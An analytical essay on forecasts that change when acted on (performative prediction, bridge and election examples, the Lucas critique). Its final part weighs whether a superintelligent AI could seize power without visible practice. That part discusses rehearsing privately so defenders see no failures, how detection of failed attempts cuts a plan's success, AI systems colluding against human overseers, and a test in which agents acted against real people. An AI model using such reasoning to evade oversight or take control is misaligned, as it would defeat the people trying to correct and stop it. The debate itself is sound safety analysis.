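A simulator that omits the defenders' response can still give the right forecast if the plan finishes before the response arrives (T is less than R). If T is greater than R, the forecast holds only for the part of the plan before the response arrives.

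Suppose an artillery unit plans to fire 100 guided shells a week for ten weeks and, for simplicity, that 70% hit in the first two weeks and 6% after that. A simulator that leaves out jamming predicts 700 hits, but the unit gets 2 × 70 + 8 × 6 = 188. If the plan had lasted only two weeks, the forecast of 140 would have been right. Some plans suffer more from a late response because their benefit comes only at the end, such as a company takeover, which may be worth nothing if left half-finished.

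| Plan | Time needed | Opponent's response | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Riper's attack on the fleet | 5 to 10 minutes | Better defence, after the restart | The plan |
| Use of Excalibur shells | Months | Effective jamming within 6 weeks | The response |
| Japan's attack on Midway | Days | An ambush, ready in advance | The response |
| Anti-poaching patrols | No end date | Poachers can move their snares at any time | Neither, so patrols need regular updates |

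Defenders' adaptation time has to be measured from when they learn of the plan, because a fast plan offers little protection if they hear of it early. At Midway, American intelligence had given detailed warning of the attack, so the American carriers were waiting before the first Japanese aircraft took off.

A planner can also replace a weapon once defenders have adapted to it. If each weapon works for R weeks and its successor arrives D weeks after it stops working, the planner has a working weapon for a fraction R/(R + D) of the time. With R = 2, this is half the time if the successor takes two weeks, but only 7% if it takes six months. Starting on the successor before the current weapon fails shortens the gap.

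The planner rarely knows R. If an effective response has a 10% chance of arriving in any given week, a four-week plan has a 66% chance of finishing before it arrives, and a 26-week plan about 6%. The planner has to estimate the weekly chance from the history of similar contests, because a simulator that lacks the response can't show how soon it will come.

A longer plan also needs a more complete simulator. A supermarket that rehearses a weekend promotion has to include the rival's price cuts, which can come within hours, but it can probably leave out the possibility that the rival buys a dairy, which takes months. To rehearse a year-long price war, it has to include the dairy purchase and anything else the rival could think of and carry out in a year.

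## Does a prediction about people hold once it is acted on?

The defenders in the last section reacted to weapons and patrols. People can also react to a prediction about themselves, and a plan rehearsed against predicted behaviour may fail if the prediction stops being true.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern used a Sherlock Holmes story to illustrate the problem in his 1928 thesis on economic forecasting. In Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Final Problem*, Holmes takes a train from London towards Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, follows in another train. Holmes can get off early at Canterbury. If Moriarty predicts that Holmes will stay on to Dover, he will go there too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty predicts that Holmes will get off at Canterbury, he should stop there, and Holmes should stay on. Any definite forecast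 of what both men will do gives one of them a reason to do something else.

Morgenstern later worked with John von Neumann, and in their 1944 book on game theory they assigned numerical payoffs to the chase. The game is zero-sum, and the table shows Moriarty's payoff.

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

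With minimax policies, Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 60% and Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 60%. Moriarty's average payoff is then 40 wherever he goes. A newspaper could print both probabilities that morning, and neither man could do better by changing his. A forecast of probabilities can therefore still hold after it is published, when a definite forecast can't. It isn't very secure, because neither man would lose anything by changing his probabilities if the other kept to his.

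### Bank runs and traffic jams

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies, which come true because people believe them. If depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A prediction can also be self-defeating. If drivers hear that a road will be clear, they switch to it and congest it.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, traces the difference to two kinds of people. "Trackers", like the depositors, do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", like the drivers, do the opposite. The distinction matters when someone checks a forecast against events, because a baseless forecast about trackers can come true, and a forecast about hermits can fail even though the forecaster understood them perfectly.

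### Publishing a forecast that comes true

Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasting is impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in their survey *Performative Prediction*. Two papers from 1954 showed that his conclusion was too strong, one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts and the other, *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani on prices.

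Suppose that 60% of a town's drivers would cross a certain bridge tomorrow if nobody published a forecast. If the radio station forecasts a share x, some drivers stay away to avoid the traffic, and the actual share is

R(x) = 0.6 − 0.3x

If the station publishes its best private estimate, 60%, only 42% of drivers cross the bridge. But it can allow for the reaction by finding a forecast that matches the turnout it produces. Solving x = 0.6 − 0.3x gives x = 0.6/1.3, so if the station publishes 46%, about 46% of drivers cross.

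The 1954 papers proved that such a forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, without sudden jumps. Simon's argument uses a square with the forecast, from 0 to 1, along the bottom and the outcome up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point where the two are equal. The curve showing the outcome of each forecast starts on the left side, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right side, on or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

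The curve doesn't have to be a straight line. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula for elections in which supporters of a near-certain winner don't bother to vote. If a candidate's chance of winning would otherwise be p and the published forecast is x, the chance becomes

0.5ψ + (1 − ψ)p, where ψ = 4(x − 0.5)²

A candidate with a 90% chance falls to 64% if a pollster publishes 90%. If the pollster publishes 78%, the chance really is 78%.

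Knowing that a correct forecast exists is much easier than finding it. Palacio-Vera points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster has to know the whole response, including how many people will believe the forecast. If only half the drivers believe the radio, the response weakens to 0.6 − 0.15x. Publishing 46% then brings 53% of drivers to the bridge, and the station should have published 52%. In Palacio-Vera's own model, though, people revise their expectations after each mistake, and if enough of them are hermits, the forecaster can be right without knowing how many believe the forecast. The forecaster must still be able to make a correct private prediction.

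Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets in which people make decisions under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow range of data.

### A person who does the opposite

Some critics also doubt the assumption of continuity because they think real social responses rarely satisfy it, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023).

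A prediction about one person can't hold if she reads it and always does the opposite. Suppose Anna reads a forecast each morning of whether she will take the lift or the stairs to her office, and then does the other. Either forecast will be wrong. Giving a probability doesn't help if she takes the lift whenever the forecast puts its chance below 50%, and the stairs otherwise. Her actual chance of taking the lift is then 100% for any forecast below 50% and 0% for any other, so it never equals the forecast.

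A crowd of people like Anna is easier to predict. Suppose each of a thousand employees takes the lift if the forecast is below a personal threshold, and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If the forecast is 30%, about 70% of them take the lift. If it is 70%, about 30% do. If it is 50%, about half do, so the forecast comes true. The 1954 theorem is therefore more useful to someone who plans for thousands of customers than to someone who faces a single rival.

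Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always learn to make calibrated predictions by choosing them partly at random, however abruptly people respond. Calibration means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Anna's forecaster, for example, could toss a coin each morning to choose between 49% and 51%. Anna would then take the lift on about half the days, which matches the average forecast. She would take it every time the forecast was 49%, but the forecasts would still pass a test that treats 49% and 51% as nearly the same.

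The forecasts still don't help anyone who wants to meet Anna in the lift. Perdomo also proved that a forecast can pass such tests while explaining none of the variation in what happens. Suppose a bank's probability of failing equals whatever probability a famous analyst announces. If the analyst announces 50%, the forecast is perfectly calibrated and as uninformative as possible. If the analyst had announced 0%, the forecast would also have been correct, and the bank would have survived.

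### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a related objection to the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. These models summarise how people behaved under past policies. That behaviour depended partly on the policies people expected, so a new policy can change the pattern that made it look attractive.

Suppose a country's records show that unemployment was low in years of high inflation. This happened because employers mistook the general rise in prices for stronger demand and hired more people. To create jobs, the government raises inflation permanently to 6%. Employers soon expect 6% and stop making the mistake, so unemployment returns to its old level while inflation stays at 6%.

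The records were accurate, but the pattern in them broke once the government had acted on it for long enough to change what employers expected. This didn't require anyone to publish a forecast. Simulations of people can become wrong in the same way if they were trained on records made before the planner started to act.

### Stable and optimal predictions

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized this feedback for machine learning. A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcome being predicted. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

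Standard machine learning theory assumes that a model's predictions don't change the data. Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed data with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. In the bridge example, θ is the published forecast x, and the outcome under D(x) is 0.6 − 0.3x.

Let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data from distribution D. A model can now be the best in two ways.

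- A model θ is stable if no other model has a lower risk on D(θ), the data that θ itself produces.
- A model θ is optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) is as low as possible, with each model judged on the data that it would produce.

A version of their coin-tossing example shows the difference. Suppose a video site displays a film more prominently if it expects a viewer to watch it. If the site forecasts a probability of x that the viewer will watch it, the real probability is 0.6 + 0.2x.

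| Forecast | Actual probability of watching | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is exactly right. The optimal one is too high, but it has a lower average error because it leads more viewers to watch, and near-certain behaviour is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. The two kinds of forecast are close when people respond only weakly to them.

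*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the possibility that an AI forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would steer towards very stable futures because they are the easiest to predict, whether or not anyone wants them.

### When retraining settles down

Companies usually cope with changing data by retraining their models on the latest results. In the bridge example, the equivalent would be for the radio station to publish each day's outcome as the next day's forecast. The table compares the original drivers with drivers who respond four times as strongly, for whom the outcome is 0.6 − 1.2x, or zero if that is negative.

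| Day | Forecast, mild response | Outcome | Forecast, steep response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.474 | 0.458 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.458 | 0.463 | 0 | 0.6 |

With the mild response, the forecast approaches the stable value of about 0.46, and each day's error is 0.3 times the previous day's. With the steep response, a forecast of about 0.27 would be correct, but retraining never reaches it, and the bridge alternates between crowded and empty days indefinitely.

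Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence:

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly people respond. If the model's parameters change by some amount, the distribution of outcomes moves by at most ε times that amount. γ measures how sharply the error rises as a prediction moves away from the best one, and β measures how fast the slope of the error changes when the data or the parameters change. Retraining converges on a single stable model if ε is below γ/β, and otherwise it may not. For squared error in the bridge example, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be less than 1. The mild drivers have an ε of 0.3 and the steep ones 1.2.

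Smaller steps can help. If the station moves its forecast only halfway towards each day's outcome, its forecasts for the steep drivers are 0.6, 0.3, 0.27 and 0.273, the last of which is almost exactly right. This doesn't work with Anna, for whom no single forecast is stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows more generally that any learning method whose average regret shrinks to zero, like the methods used in poker, converges to stability whatever the distribution map. For Anna, the stable result can only be a random mixture of forecasts.

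A stable prediction may not be the one a planner wants, though. A supermarket's prediction that its rival will match every price cut could be stable while both chains lose money on every sale. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that finding the best prediction requires much stricter assumptions than finding a stable one, and that most research has aimed at stability instead. The best prediction is also the one a leader should commit to in a leader-follower game, so the station's problem is similar to that of the guards who publish a patrol schedule.

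### How large is the effect?

The stock market is a good place to look for self-defeating predictions, because many people can profit from a published pattern and their trading tends to remove it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 academic studies. For each predictor, they calculated the returns from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest, then compared those returns over three periods.

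| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| The original study's data | 0.58% |
| After those data end, before publication | 0.40% |
| After publication | 0.26% |

After allowing for differences between the predictors, they estimated that returns were 26% lower in the second period than in the first, and 58% lower in the third. The first fall came before publication, so it probably reflects chance patterns, along with trading by some people who had seen early drafts. They attributed the remaining 32 percentage points to publication. That estimate may be too low, because the first fall includes the effect of the early trading.

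Publication dates aren't random, so other changes in the markets could have contributed. But the result held up when McLean and Pontiff allowed for a general trend over time, and other evidence also suggests that traders lowered the returns. After publication, people traded the relevant stocks more and bet more against those with low predicted returns. Returns also fell further where the strategy was cheap to carry out. An investor who read the journals could still have earned something, but less than half of what the original studies implied.

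A prediction can also be accurate and widely available but have almost no effect. From 2012 to 2023, the US state of Wisconsin ran a system that predicted whether pupils aged about 10 to 14 would finish high school on time. Schools could see the scores online. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the system with nearly ten years of data. About 97% of the pupils the system rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk.

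The researchers measured the effect of the ratings by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off for a higher-risk category. These pupils were almost identical, but schools had more reason to help those in the higher-risk category. The higher-risk rating raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to matter to many families.

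About two-thirds of schools logged in regularly, so lack of interest doesn't fully explain the result. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the education department recommended looking at high-risk pupils first but gave schools no set instructions on what to do for them. Traders can exploit a profitable pattern the same morning they read about it, but a counsellor who learns that a pupil may drop out can do little to prevent it if there is no tutor to offer.

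### Keeping the prediction secret

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which can't change events because nobody else hears them. A planner can avoid all these problems by keeping a prediction secret if nobody acts on it. But people rehearse a plan because they intend to carry it out, and others can see what they do.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a model that predicts stock prices for its owner. Even if nobody else sees the forecasts, the owner's trades move the prices. Suppose the model predicts that a $100 share will rise to $110. Someone who buys ten shares can expect to gain about $100. But a fund that tries to buy a tenth of the company may push the price up to $108 before it finishes, and most of the gain would then go to the people who sold to it.

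The results of acting on a secret prediction can also reveal it. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game learns to predict which target the defender will guard each day. The defender guards A, the richer target, three quarters of the time. On those days the attacker raids B and gains 1, and on the other days raids A and gains 3. The attacker gains 3/2 a day on average, twice the minimax guarantee.

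The attacker still picks A a quarter of the time, as an attacker without predictions would, so the choice of targets looks normal. But every raid now succeeds, whereas 3/8 of raids would normally fail. Without predictions, ten successes in a row would have a probability of about 0.9%, so the defender has good reason to suspect a leak and change how the guards are chosen. The attacker could fail on purpose now and then, but to look completely ordinary, the attacker would have to earn only the usual 3/4 and so gain nothing from the predictions.

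An opponent may be able to adapt to a prediction without seeing any sign of it. Holmes never learned what Moriarty had predicted about him, but he worked out what a clever pursuer would expect and got off the train. A rival supermarket can do the same if it knows what data its competitor has.

In some cases, a secret prediction does not change what the opponent does. The planner's action may be too small to matter, like buying ten shares. It may be over before anyone can respond, so a first raid based on a correct prediction is safer than a tenth. It may be what the planner would have done without the prediction. Or the opponent may have no better option. A shop that must sell its strawberries before they rot will cut the price on Saturday evening even if it knows that a competitor has predicted the cut.

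The effect returns when the planner acts on a large scale, keeps using the same prediction, or faces an opponent who gains by being unpredictable. These conditions are common in a long contest with a single rival.

### Data on reactions to the planner

A planner can include the opponent's reaction in the forecast, as the radio station did when it published 46%. To do this, the station had to know the 0.3 in its formula. It could have learned from records of days without forecasts that 60% of drivers use the bridge, but not how many stay away when they hear a warning. Similarly, a supermarket's records may show only how its rival treated other competitors, or how it treated the supermarket before the supermarket had a planning system.

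Past success doesn't prove a prediction right either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to an echo chamber, because the data that result from acting on a stable model never contradict it. If a supermarket never cuts prices because it predicts that its rival will match every cut, it will never find out that the rival would have ignored a small one.

The planner can sometimes calculate the reaction instead of observing it. For example, Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who change details such as their number of credit lines to get a better score. They derived the distribution map by assuming that applicants weigh the benefit of the changes against the burden of making them. But the simulation still needed a number for that burden, which a real bank would have to obtain somehow.

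Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose an experiment to test whether predictions affect outcomes. The forecaster gives different predictions to different groups and checks whether the groups' outcomes differ. The method worked in many of the settings they tried, but in others there were too few trials to detect an effect.

That is likely to be a serious limitation in a contest. Suppose the rival normally matches 50% of price cuts, but only 40% of the cuts that the supermarket times using its predictions. By a standard calculation, the supermarket would need about 390 cuts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rival matched only 10% of the timed cuts, about 20 of each kind would be enough. A price war might provide 20 cuts, but a takeover battle between two companies happens once.

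Small trials can also mislead. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied what a forecaster can learn about a whole population from a sample when both react to predictions. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted and everyone else does the opposite. For instance, a rival might ignore a price cut in three towns because it isn't worth answering, then respond to the same cut nationwide by buying the dairy.

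Rodemann and colleagues also found a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. A supermarket that tries its plan in a few towns gets clean data about small price cuts but learns little about how its rival would react to a large one. If it cuts prices everywhere, it learns how the rival reacts to a large cut, but by then the price war has started and the rival has seen the plan.

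## Could a very capable AI win an open contest without practising in it?

A supermarket that tries out its plan in public gives its rival a chance to respond. A dispute about AI centres on the same problem. If an AI with harmful aims has to learn by trying, people may see its early attempts fail, and can then improve their defences or switch it off. But if it can rehearse privately, the first attempt anyone sees may succeed.

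The dispute is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task. Nobody has built such an AI, so both sides argue from theory and from how weaker systems have performed.

### Practice as a way of learning the structure

*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues that practice matters only because it reveals how an environment works. For example, the rule of thumb "in noughts and crosses, start in the centre" means that a certain action tends to achieve a certain goal in a certain environment. Anyone who knows the goal and the environment's structure already has all the information needed to work this out. Someone who had read the rules but never played would see that the centre keeps the most options open.

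In Ruthenis's view, people overrate practice because it is usually the easiest way to learn a field's structure, and because their habits work faster than their reasoning. A superintelligent AI would have far more capacity for reasoning, so Ruthenis expects it to succeed on the first try in fields it never trained in, including the manipulation of people.

A reader objected that even a superintelligence couldn't play expertly on an unfamiliar pinball table after seeing only a photo, because the photo wouldn't show worn bumpers or uneven patches. The reader accepted that the AI wouldn't need thousands of games, since a camera tracking the ball could collect the same information much faster. Ruthenis replied that this supports the essay's main claim, because the camera replaces practice, but conceded that the essay should have explained how to learn about an environment whose structure is hidden.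 For example, engineers could in principle build a rocket that works the first time after small experiments without rockets, though this would usually cost far more than testing prototypes.

After this exchange, the two sides disagreed more about how much information from the world people have already collected than about whether an AI needs it. Ruthenis points to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which found patterns in existing data that scientists had missed.

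Knowing a game's structure is enough in principle to play it well without practice, but working out everything that follows from that structure may take more computing than anyone has. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet AlphaZero still needed 44 million games to play well. It played them in private, so an AI that wanted to rehearse unseen could practise the same way. KataGo also had the complete rules of its game, Go, and it trained for years without discovering the ring attack.

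A human opponent is also harder to measure than a pinball table. A camera can find a worn bumper before the game starts, but no sensor can record a decision the opponent hasn't made yet.

### Foreseeing the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Critics often ask how. In the book's online supplement, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* replies that anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat them, even though predicting its moves would require playing as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect that the smarter an AI acting in the real world is, the more confidently people can predict that it will achieve its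 aims, even as its individual actions become harder to predict. *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same argument about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

This is a fair reply to someone who concludes that no plan could work because they can't think of one. But people are confident that Stockfish will win because it has won so often at the same game, from an equal start. KataGo shows that a forecast based on general strength can fail. Someone who knew only that KataGo was superhuman, and that amateurs could beat the adversary trained against it, would have wrongly predicted that KataGo would beat that adversary.

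The equal start matters too, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book. Chess players begin with the same pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. An AI trying to seize power would begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies have. A head start can make up for weaker play, as it probably did in Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo, but nobody knows how large a handicap a superintelligence could overcome.

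In the Zero Energy test, AI models broke into a network by routes its designers hadn't planned. This is better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, although nobody was defending the network. A forecaster might have done better by ignoring the details and trusting the models' general skill at hacking.

### Thinking instead of testing

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a superintelligence would sometimes have to wait for results. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also in the supplement, compares this to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes rather than 18, because the hour in the shop stays the same.

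They argue that thinking can also reduce the time spent on tests. A better reasoner may notice that old data already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once. It can also skip the test by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. For example, the first GPS satellites had one clock that allowed for relativity and one that didn't, so they would work either way.

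This is more cautious than an older claim by Yudkowsky. A reader of Understanding AI recalled him writing in 2008 that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

The examples in the supplement come from science and engineering, where the things being studied don't change in response to being understood. Gravity stays the same when somebody builds a satellite that allows for two theories of it. But a government that sees a device designed for its ten most likely responses can look for a different one.

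### Simulating the world in the head

Reasoning about where each action would lead is also a form of rehearsal. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, calls it mental simulation and cites research indicating that people can handle only about three causes and six steps at a time. One professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. The forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than expected, probably because the government closed fewer failing factories than it had said it would. An AI might track thousands of causes, follow several lines of inquiry at once, and correct its model after each mistake.

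Sotala's main evidence that better reasoning helps comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting contests. The best participants, known as superforecasters, beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, although most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects. In the first year they scored 0.25 and the other participants scored 0.37, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering "50%" gives 0.5. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Sotala infers that people are probably not close to the limits of prediction, and that modest improvements in reasoning could make it possible to predict much further ahead.

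But the questions in these contests had definite answers, such as whether Greece would still be in the EU on a certain date, and the forecasters took no part in the events. They also received regular scores, and by the end of the second year the superforecasters' score had improved to 0.07, so the contests are evidence that practice helps, as well as reasoning. Sotala notes that people in fields with little feedback, such as intelligence analysis, tend not to become much better than novices. An AI trying to outwit a government for the first time would get no feedback until the attempt was under way. The Polish forecast was wrong about what a government would choose to do, which is what the AI would most need to know.

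### How far ahead intelligence can see

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman assume for the sake of argument that AI will far surpass people in many fields. They argue that the extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. Better computers have greatly improved next-day weather forecasts, but at long range an elaborate model does little better than a simple average. They expect the same in business and politics, where the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict.

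They also compared test scores from the Swedish army. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors had scored about 1.2, even though the chief executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence, because boards choose chief executives for many reasons and we can infer little from differences between people about a system far outside the human range.

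Heninger (2023) shows mathematically how quickly a pinball's path becomes unpredictable. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a bumper. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would let a player predict only about four more bounces, because four bounces multiply the error by about 625. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that chaotic systems like this offer diminishing returns to intelligence.

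*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts these limits but denies that they would stop an AI from outsmarting people. The two claims are compatible, because a player who can see four bounces further than everyone else has an advantage even if nobody can see the end of the game. Chaos prevents players from planning every move in advance, but it doesn't prevent one of them from repeatedly planning a little better than the others.

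Barak and Edelman's other objection is that reality, unlike chess, can't be reset. A learner also gets few lessons from long plans because it rarely completes them. If each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, the learner will complete a fifty-action plan only about once in 200 attempts.

In 2022 they could add that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. That is no longer true, because AI companies now use it to train models for programming and other office work. But this progress has come largely in tasks that developers can restart as often as they like, such as programming exercises.

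### Data that nobody has collected

A private rehearsal needs a simulator, which somebody has to build from information about the real world. In an earlier article in Understanding AI, Lee wrote that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation". In his review, he adds that Yudkowsky and Soares undermine their own case by arguing that AI companies can't foresee what their training methods will produce because the process is too complex. Lee agrees, but he thinks living things, battles and elections are also too complex for anyone to predict fully, however intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a system too complex for people may not be too complex for a superintelligence. Heninger had a way to measure this for pinball, but neither side has one for elections.

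*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) extends the argument about data to dispute the expectation that AI systems will soon improve one another inside a data centre until they surpass people at everything. Reed argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks nobody has recorded the material they would need. Programming is an exception because the internet is full of code, whereas for negotiation or drone design it mostly contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

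Better learning methods can't help if there is nothing to learn from, and Reed doubts that simulation can supply the missing information. Some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. Customers, for example, reveal what they want only when they choose between real offers. A model improving in isolation also has no reliable way to check its progress. On one programming test, the project's human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted. Reed gives the example of *Twilight Imperium*, a 12-hour strategy board game in which plans prepared over several weeks no longer fit the game after about five minutes.

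Reed calls part of this argument a guess, and claims only that superintelligence will require wide use of AI in the economy first, not that it is impossible. The office shops fit the argument, since real customers found tricks that simulated ones hadn't. AdA, the program that learned hidden rules within minutes, is evidence against it, since an AI might leave the data centre without the relevant experience and acquire it very quickly. Reed answers that researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without testing them on varied real problems. AdA weakens that answer, because it adapted to new tasks after training only on artificial ones. But the new tasks came from the same range as the old, and no opponent was trying to mislead it.

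### Opponents who have AI too

So far the argument has compared an AI with people who have no AI of their own. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish an AI's capability, roughly what it can do, from its power, roughly how much it can change the world. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The paper lists many ways to control AI, including audits, automatic shut-offs and giving a system only the access it needs.

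A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, notes that their account of how people and AI will divide the work isn't meant to cover superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually conceived. Their account therefore answers Yudkowsky and Soares only if the idea is incoherent or the same controls would work on a much more capable system.

Barak and Edelman imagine a firm consisting entirely of AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They doubt that the all-AI firm would have a large advantage, because its competitor would also have AI for the work that AI does best. Lee makes the same point with chess, where a person playing against Stockfish has an even chance if they copy the moves of a second Stockfish. He expects competing companies to produce similar models within months of each other, so he asks whether the best AI could defeat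 people advised by the second-best.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep the other AI systems on their side, and that the systems might cooperate with one another instead. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, answers that controlling them may be easier than the book assumes, and that control needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. This part of the dispute hardly depends on practice; it depends on whether defenders can trust their own AI. If they can, a hostile system has to surprise opponents nearly as capable as it is, but otherwise having more AI may not help the defenders.

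Kraus also criticises the book's fictional takeover for assuming that nobody is paying attention. The AI in the story can solve the Riemann hypothesis, but the company does no serious safety testing, and the authorities never suspect an AI of the attacks. In reality, the UK's AI Security Institute was already testing models for dangerous abilities in November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge made with Claude. The institute had also published an account of AI agents acting against real people. That supports Kraus, though the incident happened during one of the institute's own tests.

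### A plan with ten steps

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether people notice failures. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must work, and each has a 90% chance of working regardless of how the others turn out. These numbers are only illustrative.

Without retries, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Now allow one retry per step, but suppose that a share d of first failures alerts the defenders, who then stop the plan. If p is the chance that a single try works, each step succeeds with probability

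s = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)p

and the whole plan with probability s¹⁰.

| Retry allowed? | First failures that alert defenders | Each step succeeds | Whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | 90% | 35% |
| Yes | None | 99% | 90% |
| Yes | One in ten | 98.1% | 83% |
| Yes | Half | 94.5% | 57% |
| Yes | Nine in ten | 90.9% | 39% |

Being able to retry without penalty turns a plan that probably fails into one that probably works, but most of the benefit disappears if people notice most failures. If each failed try has a 50% chance of alerting the defenders, even unlimited retries raise the plan's chance of success only from 57% to 58%.

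Better foresight can replace retries. An AI whose private rehearsal raised its chance of success at each step from 90% to 99% would succeed overall 90% of the time without retrying any step. Ruthenis, Yudkowsky and Soares think reasoning could produce this improvement. Lee and Reed doubt that it could for steps that depend on how people react.

The assumption of independence also matters. Suppose all ten steps depend on one belief about how people will behave, and that belief has a 10% chance of being wrong. Every step works if the belief is right and fails if it is wrong. The plan then succeeds 90% of the time without retries, and retrying doesn't help because it repeats the same mistake. Most plans fall between this case and full independence.

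The table also covers only one attempt. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one strategy that works. Five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance, would give an 88% chance of at least one success, assuming the defenders learn nothing from the failed attempts.

### Ways round the missing practice

A very capable AI might win without practice by choosing a plan that needs little prediction. A minimax policy doesn't depend on guessing what the opponent will do, and a plan with three steps that each have a 90% chance of working succeeds 73% of the time, even without retries. Someone with overwhelming force can also succeed without knowing much about how the other side will react. But a minimax guarantee covers only the moves included in the analysis, and the result it guarantees may be too poor to be useful. An AI that starts with few resources would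 also need a longer plan to acquire overwhelming force, with more steps that could fail where others can see.

An AI could also adjust while it acts. The essayist Gwern, quoted by a reader of Understanding AI, argues that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fairly simple control systems can hold it in place by making fast corrections. A pinball player with flippers doesn't have to foresee 12 bounces, because they can correct the ball's path with each hit.

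This is a good answer to the argument from chaos. It works less well against people, who can also correct their course and may hide information the AI needs. Thinking quickly also helps little while the AI waits a week for a reply. The AI can't take back some steps, such as an open attack, and its time to adjust ends once the defenders respond.

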